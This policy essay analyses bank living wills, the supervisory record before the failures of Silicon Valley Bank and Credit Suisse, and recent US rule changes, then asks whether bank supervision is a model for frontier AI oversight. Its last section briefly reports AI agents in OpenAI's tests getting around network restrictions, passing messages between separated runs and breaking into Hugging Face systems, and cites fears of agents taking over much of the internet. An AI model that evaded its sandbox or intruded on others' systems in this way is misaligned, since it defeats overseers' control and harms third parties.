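Living wills have no numerical pass mark. Officials told GAO that senior staff and board members mostly use their professional judgment. GAO read the staff's papers on 27 plans from ten banks and found that staff had considered the nature of each weakness, its possible effect and how likely that effect was. Using judgment is reasonable for a plan that nobody can test in full, but it leaves a bank unsure what will count as a failure. Banks had the same complaint about the Federal Reserve's review of their capital planning.

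### From eleven rejections to none

The largest banks filed their first plans in 2012 and their second in October 2013. In the summer of 2014 the regulators rejected all eleven of the second plans, according to *Breathing Life Into Living Wills*, a report by the campaign group Better Markets. Formally, only the FDIC declared the plans not credible. The Federal Reserve told the banks to improve them but did not join that finding, so the law's penalties did not apply.

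The Federal Reserve and the FDIC first acted together in April 2016, when they found that five of the eight largest American banks had filed plans in 2015 that were not credible. The five were Bank of America, BNY Mellon, JPMorgan, State Street and Wells Fargo, and GAO counted 18 deficiencies in their plans. The FDIC alone rejected Goldman Sachs's plan and the Federal Reserve alone rejected Morgan Stanley's, so only Citigroup avoided a rejection from either agency.

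Wells Fargo did not fix all the deficiencies in its living will in time. In December 2016 the agencies barred it from setting up international banking units or buying non-bank subsidiaries. *Resolving "Too Big to Fail"* (Cetorelli and Traina, 2018) uses the case to show that having a plan rejected can be costly. The agencies lifted the ban in April 2017 after the bank revised its plan.

The regulators have not found a deficiency at any of the eight banks since then. The only two other deficiencies on record were in a foreign bank's 2021 plan. GAO also counted 151 shortcomings at the largest American and foreign banks between the 2013 and 2023 plans. Of all the weaknesses it counted, 86% were in plans from 2013 to 2015, and the most common problem areas were liquidity and operations.

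The drop probably reflects both better plans and a clearer idea of what the agencies wanted. When the agencies rejected the 2015 plans in 2016, they published detailed guidance for the next round, and the banks wrote their 2017 plans to fit it. Gould complains that the banks failed a standard nobody had told them about. If he is right, the 2016 rejections made the banks look less prepared than they were, and the later improvement was smaller than the counts suggest.

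The agencies want a bank to be able to model how it would close its derivatives contracts, counterparty by counterparty. When they reviewed the 2023 plans, they asked banks to do this under conditions that differed from those in the plan. They found weaknesses at Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan, four of the largest derivatives dealers in the world, more than ten years after the banks' first living wills. The test was useful because the banks could not prepare their answers in advance, and a real failure would not follow the scenario in the plan.

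### The May 2026 review

On 22 May 2026 the agencies announced that they had found no shortcomings or deficiencies in the resolution plans that the eight largest American banks and 56 foreign ones filed in July 2025. They also judged that the four banks with derivatives weaknesses had fixed them (Federal Reserve, *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters*, 2026). In late September they sent letters to a further 15 groups about plans from October 2025 (Federal Reserve, *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters for 15 banking organizations*, 2026).

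The clean result is less impressive than it sounds because the eight American banks had filed the shorter, targeted plans, and most of the foreign banks had probably filed only changes. The law firm Moore & Van Allen notes that in every earlier round at least one of the largest American banks had received a shortcoming. It also notes that the agencies accepted the derivatives repairs partly because the banks' own risk managers and internal auditors had confirmed them. Those staff are independent of the traders, so their confirmation has some value, but supervisors found the original weakness by running their own test.

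The review produced some evidence beyond paperwork. In exercises where they had less money than their plans called for, the banks showed how they would sell assets faster, delay less urgent payments and draw on backup sources of cash. The agencies expect to do more such tests with the next full plans in 2027. They gave the banks much less instruction than usual on what those plans should contain.

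### Gould's abstention

Gould also sits on the FDIC's board, and he abstained when it voted on the letters. He called them "relatively benign" in a statement the OCC (2026) published that day, but objected to the process behind them as "extralegal".

Gould's legal complaint is similar to the one banks made about the stress test. Congress asked for plans, and the agencies then used guidance and feedback letters to add demands for capital and cash. Banks treat these demands as binding because ignoring them could lead to a rejection. The agencies issued the main guidance in 2016 but did not invite public comment on it until 2018. Gould also thinks the demands keep growing. Banks first had to write a plan, then show that they had the systems to carry it out, and now have to show how they check those systems. He has a good case on procedure, but whether the demands are sensible is a separate question.

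Gould argues that living wills are of little use. He says the failure of a giant bank will "almost certainly not" follow its plan, and that the documents are too long for managers or officials to use in an emergency. In 2023 the authorities set existing plans aside when they dealt with Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse. Gould would have large banks file only every five to ten years and update only what has changed, according to American Banker's *Gould floats bare-bones resolution planning revamp*.

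If a failure will not follow the plan, as he argues, it makes sense to ask banks what they would do with less money than expected, yet this is one of the demands he objects to. A ten-year gap would also be risky because banks can change quickly. First Citizens roughly doubled in size in 2023 when it bought most of Silicon Valley Bank.

FDIC chairman Travis Hill has said the agency will discuss changes to the living will process with the Federal Reserve. Abroad, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among large economies, has reaffirmed its support for resolution planning, according to JD Supra's *Resolution Planning Faces Regulatory Uncertainty*.

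### The FDIC's separate rule for insured banks

A living will under section 165(d) covers the whole group and assumes an ordinary bankruptcy. When an insured bank fails, the FDIC takes it over under a different law, and since 2012 the FDIC has required large insured banks to send it plans for that event. The current version of the rule, from 2024, covers 48 banks with at least $50 billion of assets.

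On 25 June 2026 the FDIC proposed to cut what these banks submit by more than half and to exempt those with less than $100 billion. The remaining 32 would file every three years. Hill said the old approach had produced "lengthy narrative plans" instead of the information the FDIC needs (Seay, 2026, S&P Global). The main changes below come from a law firm's memo, Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions* (2026).

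| Banks would no longer send | Banks would send, in some cases for the first time |
|---|---|
| An imagined failure and a strategy for handling it | A map of their computer systems |
| An estimate of what the bank would be worth in failure | The times each day when they stop processing deposits and loans |
| An analysis of obstacles to separating the bank from its parent | A description of how they rely on affiliates from day to day |
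| An assessment of their own readiness | Details of derivatives and similar contracts, including those of subsidiaries |
| A public version of the plan | The names of key staff who also work for an affiliate |

The information on the right is probably more useful to the FDIC than most of what it would give up. An official who closes a bank on a Friday needs to know exactly when money stops leaving it, and a hypothetical failure scenario written two years earlier will not help with that. The information is also factual, so the FDIC can check it. Losing the analysis of obstacles matters more, because a bank knows better than anyone which of its systems would stop working without its parent. Under the proposal, the FDIC would have to work this out from the bank's description.

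Under the proposal, the FDIC would also stop judging whether submissions are credible and testing whether banks can do what they describe. As a partial substitute, the FDIC has proposed lower insurance premiums for banks that can fill an online data room for potential buyers within a set time, or give the FDIC access to the necessary systems. This would show which participating banks have usable records, but banks with poor records are the least likely to volunteer.

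Gould voted for the proposal but wants the final rule to go further (Gould 2026, *Full Remarks of Jonathan V. Gould*). He thinks the FDIC should rebuild its own ability to handle failures instead of outsourcing the work to banks. His January speech cites the FDIC's inspector general, who concluded in 2024 that the agency was not ready enough to handle the failure of large regional banks. But the inspector general blamed the poor state of the plans partly on a pause in collecting them from 2018 to 2021 and on a shortage of staff to review them. That suggests the FDIC neglected the plans, not that it was wrong to require them.

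Comments on the proposal were due by 31 August, according to Orrick's *FDIC proposes assessment and resolution submission changes for insured depository institutions* (2026). The FDIC has already excused every bank now covered from filing in 2027.

### Did the plans change the banks?

Living wills could have done some good even if nobody ever follows one. If investors believe that a giant bank can fail without a rescue, they will charge it more for funding, and it loses an advantage it had only because it was too big to fail. Cetorelli, an economist at the New York Fed, and Traina, then at the University of Chicago, looked for this effect in data from 2009 to 2016.

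Cetorelli and Traina studied 23 American banks that had to write living wills and 136 that did not. Because no bank in the second group resembles JPMorgan, they compared each of the 23 with a weighted mix of smaller banks whose funding costs had moved in the same way before the rule applied. Afterwards, the 23 banks' funding costs were about 0.22 percentage points higher than those of the comparison mixes, a difference of roughly 10% of total funding costs. Cetorelli and Traina interpret this as a fall in the banks' hidden subsidy of $42 billion a year, about $30 billion of it at Citigroup, Bank of America and JPMorgan.

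Two details support their reading. The increase was larger at banks whose failure would have threatened the financial system more, and the cost of deposits did not change, as one would expect if insurance already protects most depositors.

There are good reasons to doubt that living wills caused the increase. The same banks faced stress tests and higher capital requirements in the same years. The three different dates at which banks started filing are of limited help in separating the effects, because the dates depended on bank size, as did much of the other regulation. The twins were also poor matches. The average bank with a living will had a stock market value of $40.6 billion, against $8.9 billion for its twin. The biggest increase, 0.88 points, was at Discover, a credit card lender that few people considered too big to fail, while Wells Fargo's was 0.09.

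The results for bonds are even harder to explain. Under single point of entry, the parent's bondholders absorb losses that a rescue would have spared them, so they should be the first to demand a higher return. Yet Cetorelli and Traina found that nearly all the effect came from shareholders, whose required return rose by about 0.8 percentage points. The rise in the cost of debt other than deposits was small and uncertain. They reply that much of this debt consists of repos and other short-term borrowing, which is safe with or without a rescue. That may be true, but then they cannot tell from their data whether the parent's bondholders believe in the plans. The agencies were also rejecting plans for much of the period, which gave investors reason to doubt them.

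The evidence that banks simplified themselves is better, although nobody has measured the change well. Cetorelli and Traina mention in their conclusion that the banks seem to have reduced their number of subsidiaries. They also found that the banks borrowed less relative to their size. Gould, who thinks the agencies should not have used guidance to shape banks, says the guidance led banks to reorganise and to build the agencies' expectations into how they create and run subsidiaries. The policy probably did change the banks, since a critic and two supporters agree that it did.

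Supervisors now also have information that Parkinson lacked about banks' main subsidiaries, the services those subsidiaries share and their likely need for cash. The accuracy of this information still depends on the banks. GAO took its counts of weaknesses from the agencies' own letters and did not test whether any plan would work. It reports that some plans from 2021 made optimistic assumptions about the help a failing bank would receive.

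No giant American bank has failed since the first plans arrived, so nobody knows whether customers would stay with a bank whose parent is bankrupt, which is the most important part of the strategy. The government's preparations are also incomplete. In 2023 the FDIC's inspector general made 17 recommendations on how the agency should prepare to take over a failing financial group, and by March 2025 it had fully dealt with seven. The unfinished work included plans for individual financial market utilities, such as clearing houses, and FDIC officials told GAO that staff cuts might delay it.

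## What supervisors knew when Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse failed

Two large banks failed after the reforms, within ten days of each other in March 2023. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a Californian bank with about $210 billion of assets, had grown so fast that many of the rules for large banks did not yet apply to it. Credit Suisse, a global Swiss bank, had been subject to the post-crisis reforms from the start. Examiners had told both banks about serious weaknesses long before they failed.

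A supervisor can let a bank fail by misjudging its risks, or by judging them correctly but doing too little about them. Better data and models help only with the first problem.

### A bank full of long-dated bonds

SVB held deposits for technology start-ups and the venture capital funds that invest in them. Investors invested heavily in start-ups during the pandemic, and the start-ups deposited much of the money at SVB. The bank's assets grew from $71 billion to $211 billion between 2019 and 2021, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, a summary of its 2023 review of the failure.

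SVB put most of the new money into long-dated bonds while interest rates were very low, and the bonds lost value when rates rose in 2022. These are rounded figures from the group's accounts at the end of that year:

| | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Bonds the bank meant to hold until they matured, at cost | 91 |
| Market value of those bonds | 76 |
| Other bonds, at market value | 26 |
| Loans | 74 |
| Cash | 14 |
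| Deposits | 173 |
| Shareholders' equity | 16 |

Accounting rules let a bank carry bonds at cost if it intends to hold them to maturity, so the $15 billion loss on SVB's largest group of bonds did not reduce its reported equity of $16 billion. If SVB had sold all those bonds, it would have had about $1 billion of equity left, before tax. Anyone could work this out from the accounts, which gave the bonds' market value as well as their cost.

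A bank can survive such a loss if its depositors stay, since the bonds will pay back in full. SVB's depositors had good reason to leave. American deposit insurance covers up to $250,000 per customer, and *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) reports that 94% of SVB's deposits were uninsured. Many customers also shared the same few investors, who could advise them all to leave on the same morning.

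During 2022, start-ups found it harder to raise money, and SVB's customers began to spend what they had. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise new capital. Customers tried to withdraw $42 billion over the next day, about a quarter of all deposits, and SVB ended 9 March with a negative cash balance of $958 million, according to Hewlett (2023), who headed the Californian agency that supervised the bank alongside the Federal Reserve. Managers expected customers to ask for another $100 billion on 10 March. Washington Mutual, the largest American bank to fail in 2008, had lost $19 billion of deposits over 16 days.

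California's banking regulator closed SVB on 10 March. The bank might have bought some time by borrowing from the Federal Reserve's discount window, which lends to banks against collateral. But SVB had not tested borrowing from the window in 2022 and did not have the right collateral in place.

SVB never took the Federal Reserve's stress test. Its average assets exceeded $100 billion in June 2021, but the rules gave newly large banks a long transition, so its first test would have come in 2024. An earlier test might have done more harm than good, because the main scenario in those years assumed falling interest rates.

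### What examiners had written

After SVB failed, the Federal Reserve published many of its confidential letters to the bank, so outsiders can see what its examiners concluded and when. Examiners issue two kinds of notice, a matter requiring attention (MRA) and, for more urgent problems, a matter requiring immediate attention. The dates below come from the *Executive Summary* and the supervision chapter of the Federal Reserve's review.

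| Date | What examiners did |
|---|---|
| 2017 to 2021 | Rated SVB's liquidity "strong" every year and everything else "satisfactory" |
| 2020, 2021 and 2022 | Noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed interest rate risk, but raised them only as advice |
| November 2021 | Sent six formal notices about liquidity planning |
| May 2022 | Sent three urgent notices about the board, risk management and internal audit |
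| August 2022 | Downgraded the bank's management, but still rated its liquidity and capital satisfactory |
| November 2022 | Sent the first formal notice about interest rate risk |
| 1 December 2022 | Warned senior colleagues that SVB might have to sell its bonds at a loss if customers kept withdrawing money |
| 10 March 2023 | Still had an informal enforcement agreement in draft when the bank closed |

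The December warning described SVB's failure almost exactly, three months before it happened. Customers had already moved $49 billion out of the bank and its investment products that year. In mid-February, staff also briefed the Federal Reserve's board on banks that had lost money on bonds and named SVB as an example.

Yet the examiners' priorities were elsewhere for most of the period. SVB had 31 open notices when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Sorting the Federal Reserve's list of them by subject gives this:

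| Subject | Open notices |
|---|---|
| Computer systems, data security and suppliers | 15 |
| Liquidity | 6 |
| Board, risk management and internal audit | 3 |
| Lending and loan-loss estimates | 3 |
| Money laundering and sanctions | 2 |
| Interest rate risk | 1 |
| Trust services | 1 |

Nearly half of the supervisors' notices to Silicon Valley Bank concerned computers and suppliers, which had little to do with its failure. Six on liquidity and three on management were closely related to it, and supervisors had issued all nine at least nine months before the bank closed.

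The documents suggest that supervisors were late to understand the danger of SVB's interest rate risk, which they did not regard as material until the end of 2022. In the first half of that year the bank forecast that rising rates would increase its income, and it did not tell examiners until October that income would fall. The usual measure of funding for a bank of its size also misled them. It counted SVB's big deposits as stable "core" funding because they were neither large time deposits nor money from brokers, and it did not take into account that most were uninsured.

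From July 2022 SVB repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress test, a breach of federal regulation that should have led to an urgent notice. Supervisors accepted the bank's description of the shortfall as "operational". SVB's managers then made the test's assumptions less conservative. In April they had already dealt with a breach of an interest rate limit by changing their assumption about how long deposits would stay. Ten years earlier, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office had also got back within a limit by changing a model. Supervisors could see the changes at both banks, and had reason to be suspicious of them even without knowing the true risk.

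### Barr's review

Michael Barr, then vice chair for supervision, published the Federal Reserve's review of SVB's failure on 28 April 2023, seven weeks after the bank failed. He explained in his cover letter that he had overseen the review and that staff who had played no part in supervising SVB wrote it (Federal Reserve (2023)). The staff blamed SVB's board and managers first. They also concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was as it grew, and had been too slow to make it fix the problems they found.

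In 2018 Congress raised the size at which the strictest rules apply automatically, and the following year the Federal Reserve loosened its own rules for mid-sized and large regional banks. The fourth conclusion by Barr's staff, which started a long argument, was that these changes and a less assertive approach to supervision had held examiners back.

In July 2018 the Federal Reserve raised the threshold for its more intensive large-bank supervision from $50 billion of assets to $100 billion, which delayed that supervision at SVB by at least three years. The hours examiners spent on SVB fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic, while the bank was growing fast.

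The looser capital and liquidity rules mattered less than it may seem. Under the old rules, SVB would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022 and would have had to address the shortfall. It would also have had to deduct unrealised losses on some of its bonds, cutting its regulatory capital by $1.9 billion. Neither version of the rules would have counted the $15 billion loss on the bonds it held to maturity. The review said that tougher requirements might not have prevented the failure, and that SVB might have kept its assets or foreign business small enough to avoid them.

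The claim that supervision became less assertive rests mainly on interviews, in which staff repeatedly said they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting, although no formal policy required this. In one documented case that fits the claim, examiners told SVB in 2021 to expect an enforcement agreement on its computer systems, then dropped it because they thought policymakers would not support it. bankregblog, a blog on bank regulation, called these conclusions the most interesting in the review and the most nebulous.

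Two other agencies soon reviewed many of the same events but did not blame a change of policy as directly. The Federal Reserve's inspector general concluded that examiners should have looked closely at the risk that rising rates posed to SVB's bonds (Federal Reserve OIG (2023)). GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) reports that supervisors had identified concerns at SVB and Signature Bank, a New York bank that failed the same weekend, as early as 2018 without taking enforcement action. GAO blamed this partly on procedures that did not make clear when an examiner should move from a notice to an order.

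### Bowman's review

After Michelle Bowman succeeded Barr in 2025, she hired Starling, a consulting firm that specialises in organisational behaviour, to examine the failure again. She presented its first findings in London on 18 September 2026. According to her summary, supervisory staff "knew, or should have known" by March 2022 about SVB's vulnerabilities, which were its losses on bonds, its uninsured deposits and its unreadiness to borrow from the Federal Reserve.

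Starling attributed the delay to a long-standing "culture of risk aversion", in which staff thought it safer for themselves to do nothing than to act and be wrong. Staff were also unsure who had the authority to decide. The firm cleared the 2018 changes and Randal Quarles, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision when it made them. NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026) reports that Starling cleared Quarles because he left the post in October 2021, before the problems became most apparent.

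In April 2022, Silicon Valley Bank's improved liquidity framework showed that the bank would be $35 billion short of funds after 30 days of stress, according to *New SVB Report Says Finance Risks Can’t Be Handled at Meetings Speed*, a PYMNTS article on a second Starling report released at the end of November 2026. This is stronger evidence for the early date than anything in the September summary. But the calculation was the bank's own, and what matters here is when supervisors saw it and how they interpreted it.

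The phrase "knew, or should have known" covers two different failures. Staff who knew of a problem needed courage or authority to act on it, while staff who should have known needed training, time or better measures of risk. The published record suggests that supervisors knew about Silicon Valley Bank's weak liquidity planning by November 2021, and that they should have known about its interest rate risk but had not grasped it a year later. March 2022 also seems early for the bond losses, because the Federal Reserve began raising rates in the middle of that month and most of the losses came afterwards. In October, Bowman gave a more cautious date, saying that supervisors had known of the risks at least nine months before the failure (EconoTimes' *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says* (2026)).

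Barr's staff and Starling both found examiners who waited for certainty and consensus. They disagreed about when this began, and the evidence is mixed. The New York Fed's post-mortem on the 2008 crisis had already criticised deference and a culture of consensus, so Starling has good grounds for calling the problem long-standing. Policy after 2018 could still have made it worse. Quarles's departure in October 2021 is also weak evidence about his influence, since staff keep their habits when a boss leaves. That autumn SVB's new examiners considered giving its governance a failing grade, but they and their colleagues decided that they lacked the evidence, partly because a previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only months before.

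The two reviews do conflict on the speed of the run. Barr's staff wrote that social media had fuelled it. Charles River Associates, a consulting firm that Starling hired, found that 96% of the social media discussion came after SVB's failure was inevitable. That is fairly good evidence that public posts did little to fuel the run, but SVB's customers could also warn one another by phone, email and private message.

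### What Barr and Bowman had at stake

Both commissioners had a personal interest in the answer. Barr took office in July 2022 and was in charge of supervision for the last eight months before SVB failed, when its liquidity failures accumulated and the enforcement agreement remained in draft. A review that traced the trouble to his predecessor's policies suited him and supported the stricter rules he wanted. In June 2023, Central Banking's *Fed's Bowman questions Barr's bank failures report* reported Bowman's complaint that the review was the work of one board member and that her colleagues had not seen it before publication.

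According to The American Prospect (2026), a left-leaning magazine, Bowman had voted for the looser rules in 2019 and had written an article for a Starling report series. In May 2023 she was already saying that supervisors and managers had neglected well-known risks, and that nobody should use the failures as a pretext for unrelated regulation (Reg Report (2023)). She blamed supervision and the bank's management again in March 2026, as the new review was starting. American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure* reports that Quarles had done work for Starling. It also quotes Dennis Kelleher of Better Markets, who predicted that Starling would support Bowman's wish to shift supervision away from procedures and documentation.

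None of this shows that either review is wrong. Bowman had a fair argument for a second look, because Barr's staff had worked in a hurry and were judging their own institution. They did not mention, for instance, that SVB's chief executive sat on the board of the San Francisco Fed, which supervised his bank. Starling also spoke to some of SVB's independent directors, whose account had been missing. But several former Federal Reserve employees, who might have known most about the mood among examiners after 2018, refused to talk to Starling.

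Readers can check many of Barr's findings against the letters the Federal Reserve published with them. The Federal Reserve had not released Starling's report when Bowman announced its findings, and a Starling co-founder said the firm could not share it without its client's permission. Campbell (2026), in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, described Starling's findings as an assessment of what three earlier government reviews had concluded. If so, the September disagreement was mainly about how to interpret a record both sides already had.

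Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called Starling's work an attempt to rewrite history. Her objection is strongest on the 2018 changes. Ruling them out as a cause of the delays requires evidence that examiners would have been just as slow without them, and the published summary offers little. Barr's staff admitted that they could not measure the effect of the changes either.

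### Credit Suisse: 108 inspections

There is less doubt that Credit Suisse's supervisor knew about the bank's problems. According to an account the Swiss regulator, FINMA, published in December 2023, its staff carried out 108 on-site inspections at the bank between 2018 and 2022. They recorded 382 points that needed correction and considered 113 of them high or critical risk. Since 2012 FINMA had also opened 43 preliminary investigations, issued nine reprimands, filed 16 criminal complaints, and completed eleven enforcement proceedings against the bank and three against individuals.

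Judging by these numbers, FINMA was not afraid to act. But the scandals at Credit Suisse continued, from spying on former executives to the losses on Archegos. FINMA said its powers were too weak, because it could not fine banks and had no regime that made named managers personally responsible for particular risks. It asked for both. FINMA had an obvious motive to blame the law after Switzerland's second-largest bank failed, but supervisors in other countries do have these powers.

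A Swiss parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2024 that Credit Suisse's board and managers were mainly responsible for its failure, and that the many interventions by the regulator, FINMA, had had only limited effect. It also criticised a "regulatory filter" that FINMA had granted in 2017. A change in accounting would have forced the group's main Swiss bank to value each of its subsidiaries separately and write some of them down, but the filter let the bank leave much of the effect out of its capital calculations. The inquiry found that without the filter, the bank would not have met its capital requirements in 2022.

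The supervisor had helped create this gap. FINMA knew about the filter, but investors and customers saw a capital ratio that looked sound. Credit Suisse as a whole reported a CET1 ratio of 14.1% at the end of 2022, well above its requirement, after customers had withdrawn about 138 billion francs in deposits that quarter. On 15 March 2023, FINMA and the Swiss National Bank announced that the bank met its capital and liquidity requirements. Four days later, the government announced that UBS would buy the bank.

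The inquiry also found that in the autumn of 2022 the finance minister told his cabinet colleagues too little about the bank's condition, partly for fear of leaks. For a similar reason, New York Fed officials had hesitated to ask for Lehman's derivatives contracts in the summer of 2008. The Swiss already had the information but were afraid to pass it on, so routine reporting would not have helped them.

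### Why the Swiss did not use their plan

Credit Suisse had a resolution plan much like the living wills of the large American banks. FINMA could have cancelled the shares and turned tens of billions of francs of the parent's bonds into new equity while the subsidiaries stayed open. It had the orders ready by that weekend in March 2023. The Financial Stability Board reviewed the episode later that year and concluded that the plan was a workable alternative.

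The authorities chose the sale because they feared that the plan would not stop the run on Credit Suisse on Monday morning and might start others. It would have given the bank more capital, but customers were leaving because they no longer trusted the bank, and officials doubted that new capital would bring them back. SVB and Signature had just failed, so imposing losses on bondholders of a global bank might have set off runs elsewhere. Lawyers also worried that American securities law could get in the way of exchanging bonds for shares. Finally, the plan needed a government-backed supply of cash, which Swiss law did not yet provide for, so the government had to create it by emergency decree that same week.

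In the sale of Credit Suisse, UBS paid shareholders 3 billion francs, while FINMA wrote off about 16 billion francs of special bonds. This angered the bondholders because shareholders normally lose everything first. A Swiss court found the write-off unlawful in October 2025, and FINMA appealed.

The officials' caution may have been right, and the inquiry credited the authorities with preventing a global financial crisis. But regulators had spent more than a decade preparing a plan that should work without anyone knowing where a bank's losses came from. They trusted the capital calculations well enough, but they doubted that depositors would keep their money in the bank, so nobody wanted to try the plan in its first real test.

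### When a supervisor acts and the bank fails anyway

A recent US bank failure suggests that enforcement cannot be relied on to fix a troubled bank. On 27 November 2026 the OCC closed United Fidelity Bank of Indiana, which had $5.9 billion of assets. The FDIC expects the failure to cost its insurance fund $1.83 billion, according to NPR's *Federal regulators close United Fidelity in biggest U.S. bank closure since 2024* (2026). That is 31% of the bank's assets, a very heavy loss for a bank that examiners were watching.

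*Biggest US Bank Failure in Over Two Years* (2026), an article on the cryptocurrency news site CryptoPotato, reports that the OCC had put United Fidelity under a formal order three years before it failed, over problems including lending, capital planning, liquidity and interest rate risk. This needs confirmation from a better source. If it is right, the OCC had identified the right problems and used a stronger tool than any the Federal Reserve used on SVB, but the bank kept losing money for three years. A formal order requires managers to improve but doesn't give them the ability to do so.

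### A higher bar for examiners' notices

Since 2 November 2026, a new rule has limited when the OCC and the FDIC may send a bank an MRA. The agencies proposed it in October 2025, and DLA Piper's *Bank Regulatory News And Trends* (Hare, Steelman and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the month's final rules. The proposed version allowed an MRA for a breach of banking law. Otherwise, the bank's practice had to depart from generally accepted standards of prudence, and the examiner had to reasonably expect it could cause material harm to the bank's finances or a material loss to the insurance fund "under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions". Examiners could still raise lesser matters, but only as suggestions that the bank could ignore.

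SVB's list of notices is a good argument for the change. A board that has to answer 15 notices about passwords, suppliers and data has less attention for the one about interest rates, and so do the examiners who must follow up on them all. Banks also complain that MRAs are hard to contest, because the process is confidential and few banks want to quarrel with their supervisor.

The objection to the new test is that it requires more certainty than examiners have while there is still time to act. The test would not have applied to SVB, because the Federal Reserve supervised the bank and the rule binds only the other two agencies. But suppose it had applied in November 2021, when examiners sent SVB six notices on liquidity. Interest rates were near zero, deposits were growing fast, and the bank was profitable and had last been rated "strong" on liquidity. An examiner would have had to persuade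 colleagues and lawyers that a run by depositors was reasonably foreseeable. That would have been easy a year later, but by then the bank's bonds had suffered most of their losses.

Examiners used the six notices as evidence for SVB's later downgrade and the draft enforcement agreement, and mere suggestions would have carried less weight. A defender of the rule could still correctly point out that the notices alone achieved little, because SVB did not fix the problems after receiving them.

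### The Federal Reserve's new principles

The Federal Reserve has similarly told its examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less time on procedures and documentation, in operating principles it published in November 2025. Bowman has argued that the old approach led both examiners and SVB to overlook or play down the interest rate and liquidity risks that caused the bank to fail (Starling Insights).

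This distinction between procedural and financial failings is weak because SVB's procedural failings hid its financial ones. SVB changed an assumption to cure a breach of a limit, and its board heard about liquidity problems months late. Both were procedural failings. The three notices that examiners sent in May 2022, on the board, risk management and internal audit, were the most accurate things they wrote about SVB that spring. Examiners who follow the new principles could still send them, but would first have to explain how a weak audit department threatens the bank's finances.

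After Starling's findings, the Federal Reserve addressed the fear of acting more directly by requiring every examination team to send senior supervisors a monthly report on any matter where it was unsure whether to act. Yeni Şafak's *Fed vice chair blames 'culture of risk aversion' for SVB collapse* reports that the aim is to let staff raise concerns without fear of reprisal. This looks like the most useful of the recent changes, because the staff supervising SVB wrote a good warning in December 2022 and then waited. A monthly report would have forced somebody senior to act on the warning or record a decision not to.

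Raising the standard that a notice must meet fits awkwardly with the rest of the programme. Starling concluded that examiners would not act unless they were certain they were right, and a higher standard gives them one more reason to wait. Staff interviewed for Barr's review said this pressure to prove more was one cause of the delays. Bowman's supporters and critics will probably read the first set of monthly reports very differently.

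### Fewer supervisors

Bowman is also cutting the staff of the Federal Reserve's Division of Supervision and Regulation by about 30%. The plan she announced in October 2025 would reduce it from about 500 people to about 350 by the end of 2026. The division works for the board in Washington and oversees the examiners at the twelve regional Reserve Banks, who do most of the work inside banks.

SVB's history gives some support to the case for a smaller head office. The San Francisco Fed had the authority to change SVB's ratings, but in practice it sought agreement from the board's staff first, and it needed their approval for an enforcement action against a bank of that size. The draft agreement had taken more than seven months and was still moving between offices when the bank failed. The additional people in Washington also did not provide a second opinion. The same board staff graded the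 San Francisco Fed's supervision, and in 2022 they praised the SVB team for its "superior ability".

Adding examiners did not make supervisors act faster. The team supervising SVB grew from about eight people to 15 by the end of 2022 and found far more problems than the smaller team had, but SVB kept its satisfactory liquidity rating until it failed.

Barr has criticised the current cuts to the board's staff, and evidence from SVB's earlier years supports him. Between 2016 and 2022, the banking industry's assets grew by 37% while the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff shrank by 3%. SVB tripled in size with only a handful of examiners, most of whom had experience only of smaller banks. They missed its interest rate risk in those years, before anyone had reason to fear acting on it. This evidence applies only indirectly, because the current cuts don't affect such teams. But the board's staff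 compare banks with one another, and they produced the February 2023 briefing that named SVB.

A smaller division in Washington could shorten or lengthen the wait for approval. The examiners in San Francisco would have gained most from a rule that let them downgrade a bank without asking Washington, and job cuts alone do not create that rule.

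## How far the bank reforms are a precedent for AI oversight

In the autumn of 2026, while American agencies were narrowing the work of bank examiners, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent for overseeing AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on every company that builds the most capable systems, known as frontier AI, to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so immediately. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised the same access at his company, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

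Amodei was partly reacting to an incident at OpenAI. Between May and July 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, got around the network restrictions in OpenAI's internal tests. They passed messages between test runs that OpenAI wanted to keep separate and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers noticed some of the traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July.

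### The argument from banking

The case for copying bank supervision has four premises:

1. Developers know much more about their systems than governments do, and the systems change too fast for detailed rules.
2. A failure could hurt people who never dealt with the company.
3. Officials who work inside a company learn things that reports and occasional tests miss.
4. Those officials can make the company act on what they find.

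*The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, is based on the first premise and points out that governments already supervise aviation, nuclear power and drug safety for this reason. It proposes a law that would forbid companies to train a model with more than a certain amount of computing power unless they accepted supervision. Banks, similarly, cannot take insured deposits without letting examiners in.

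AI developers know more about their models than governments do, but their own understanding is limited. They train a model on data rather than writing it line by line, and then have to find out by experiment what it will do. Citigroup's managers did not understand their mortgage securities in 2007 either, but somebody could have read the contracts. An examiner with full access to an AI company can learn everything the company knows, but that access does not fill the gaps in the company's own knowledge.

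Few people dispute the second premise, but opinions differ on how great the danger is. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like OpenAI's could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

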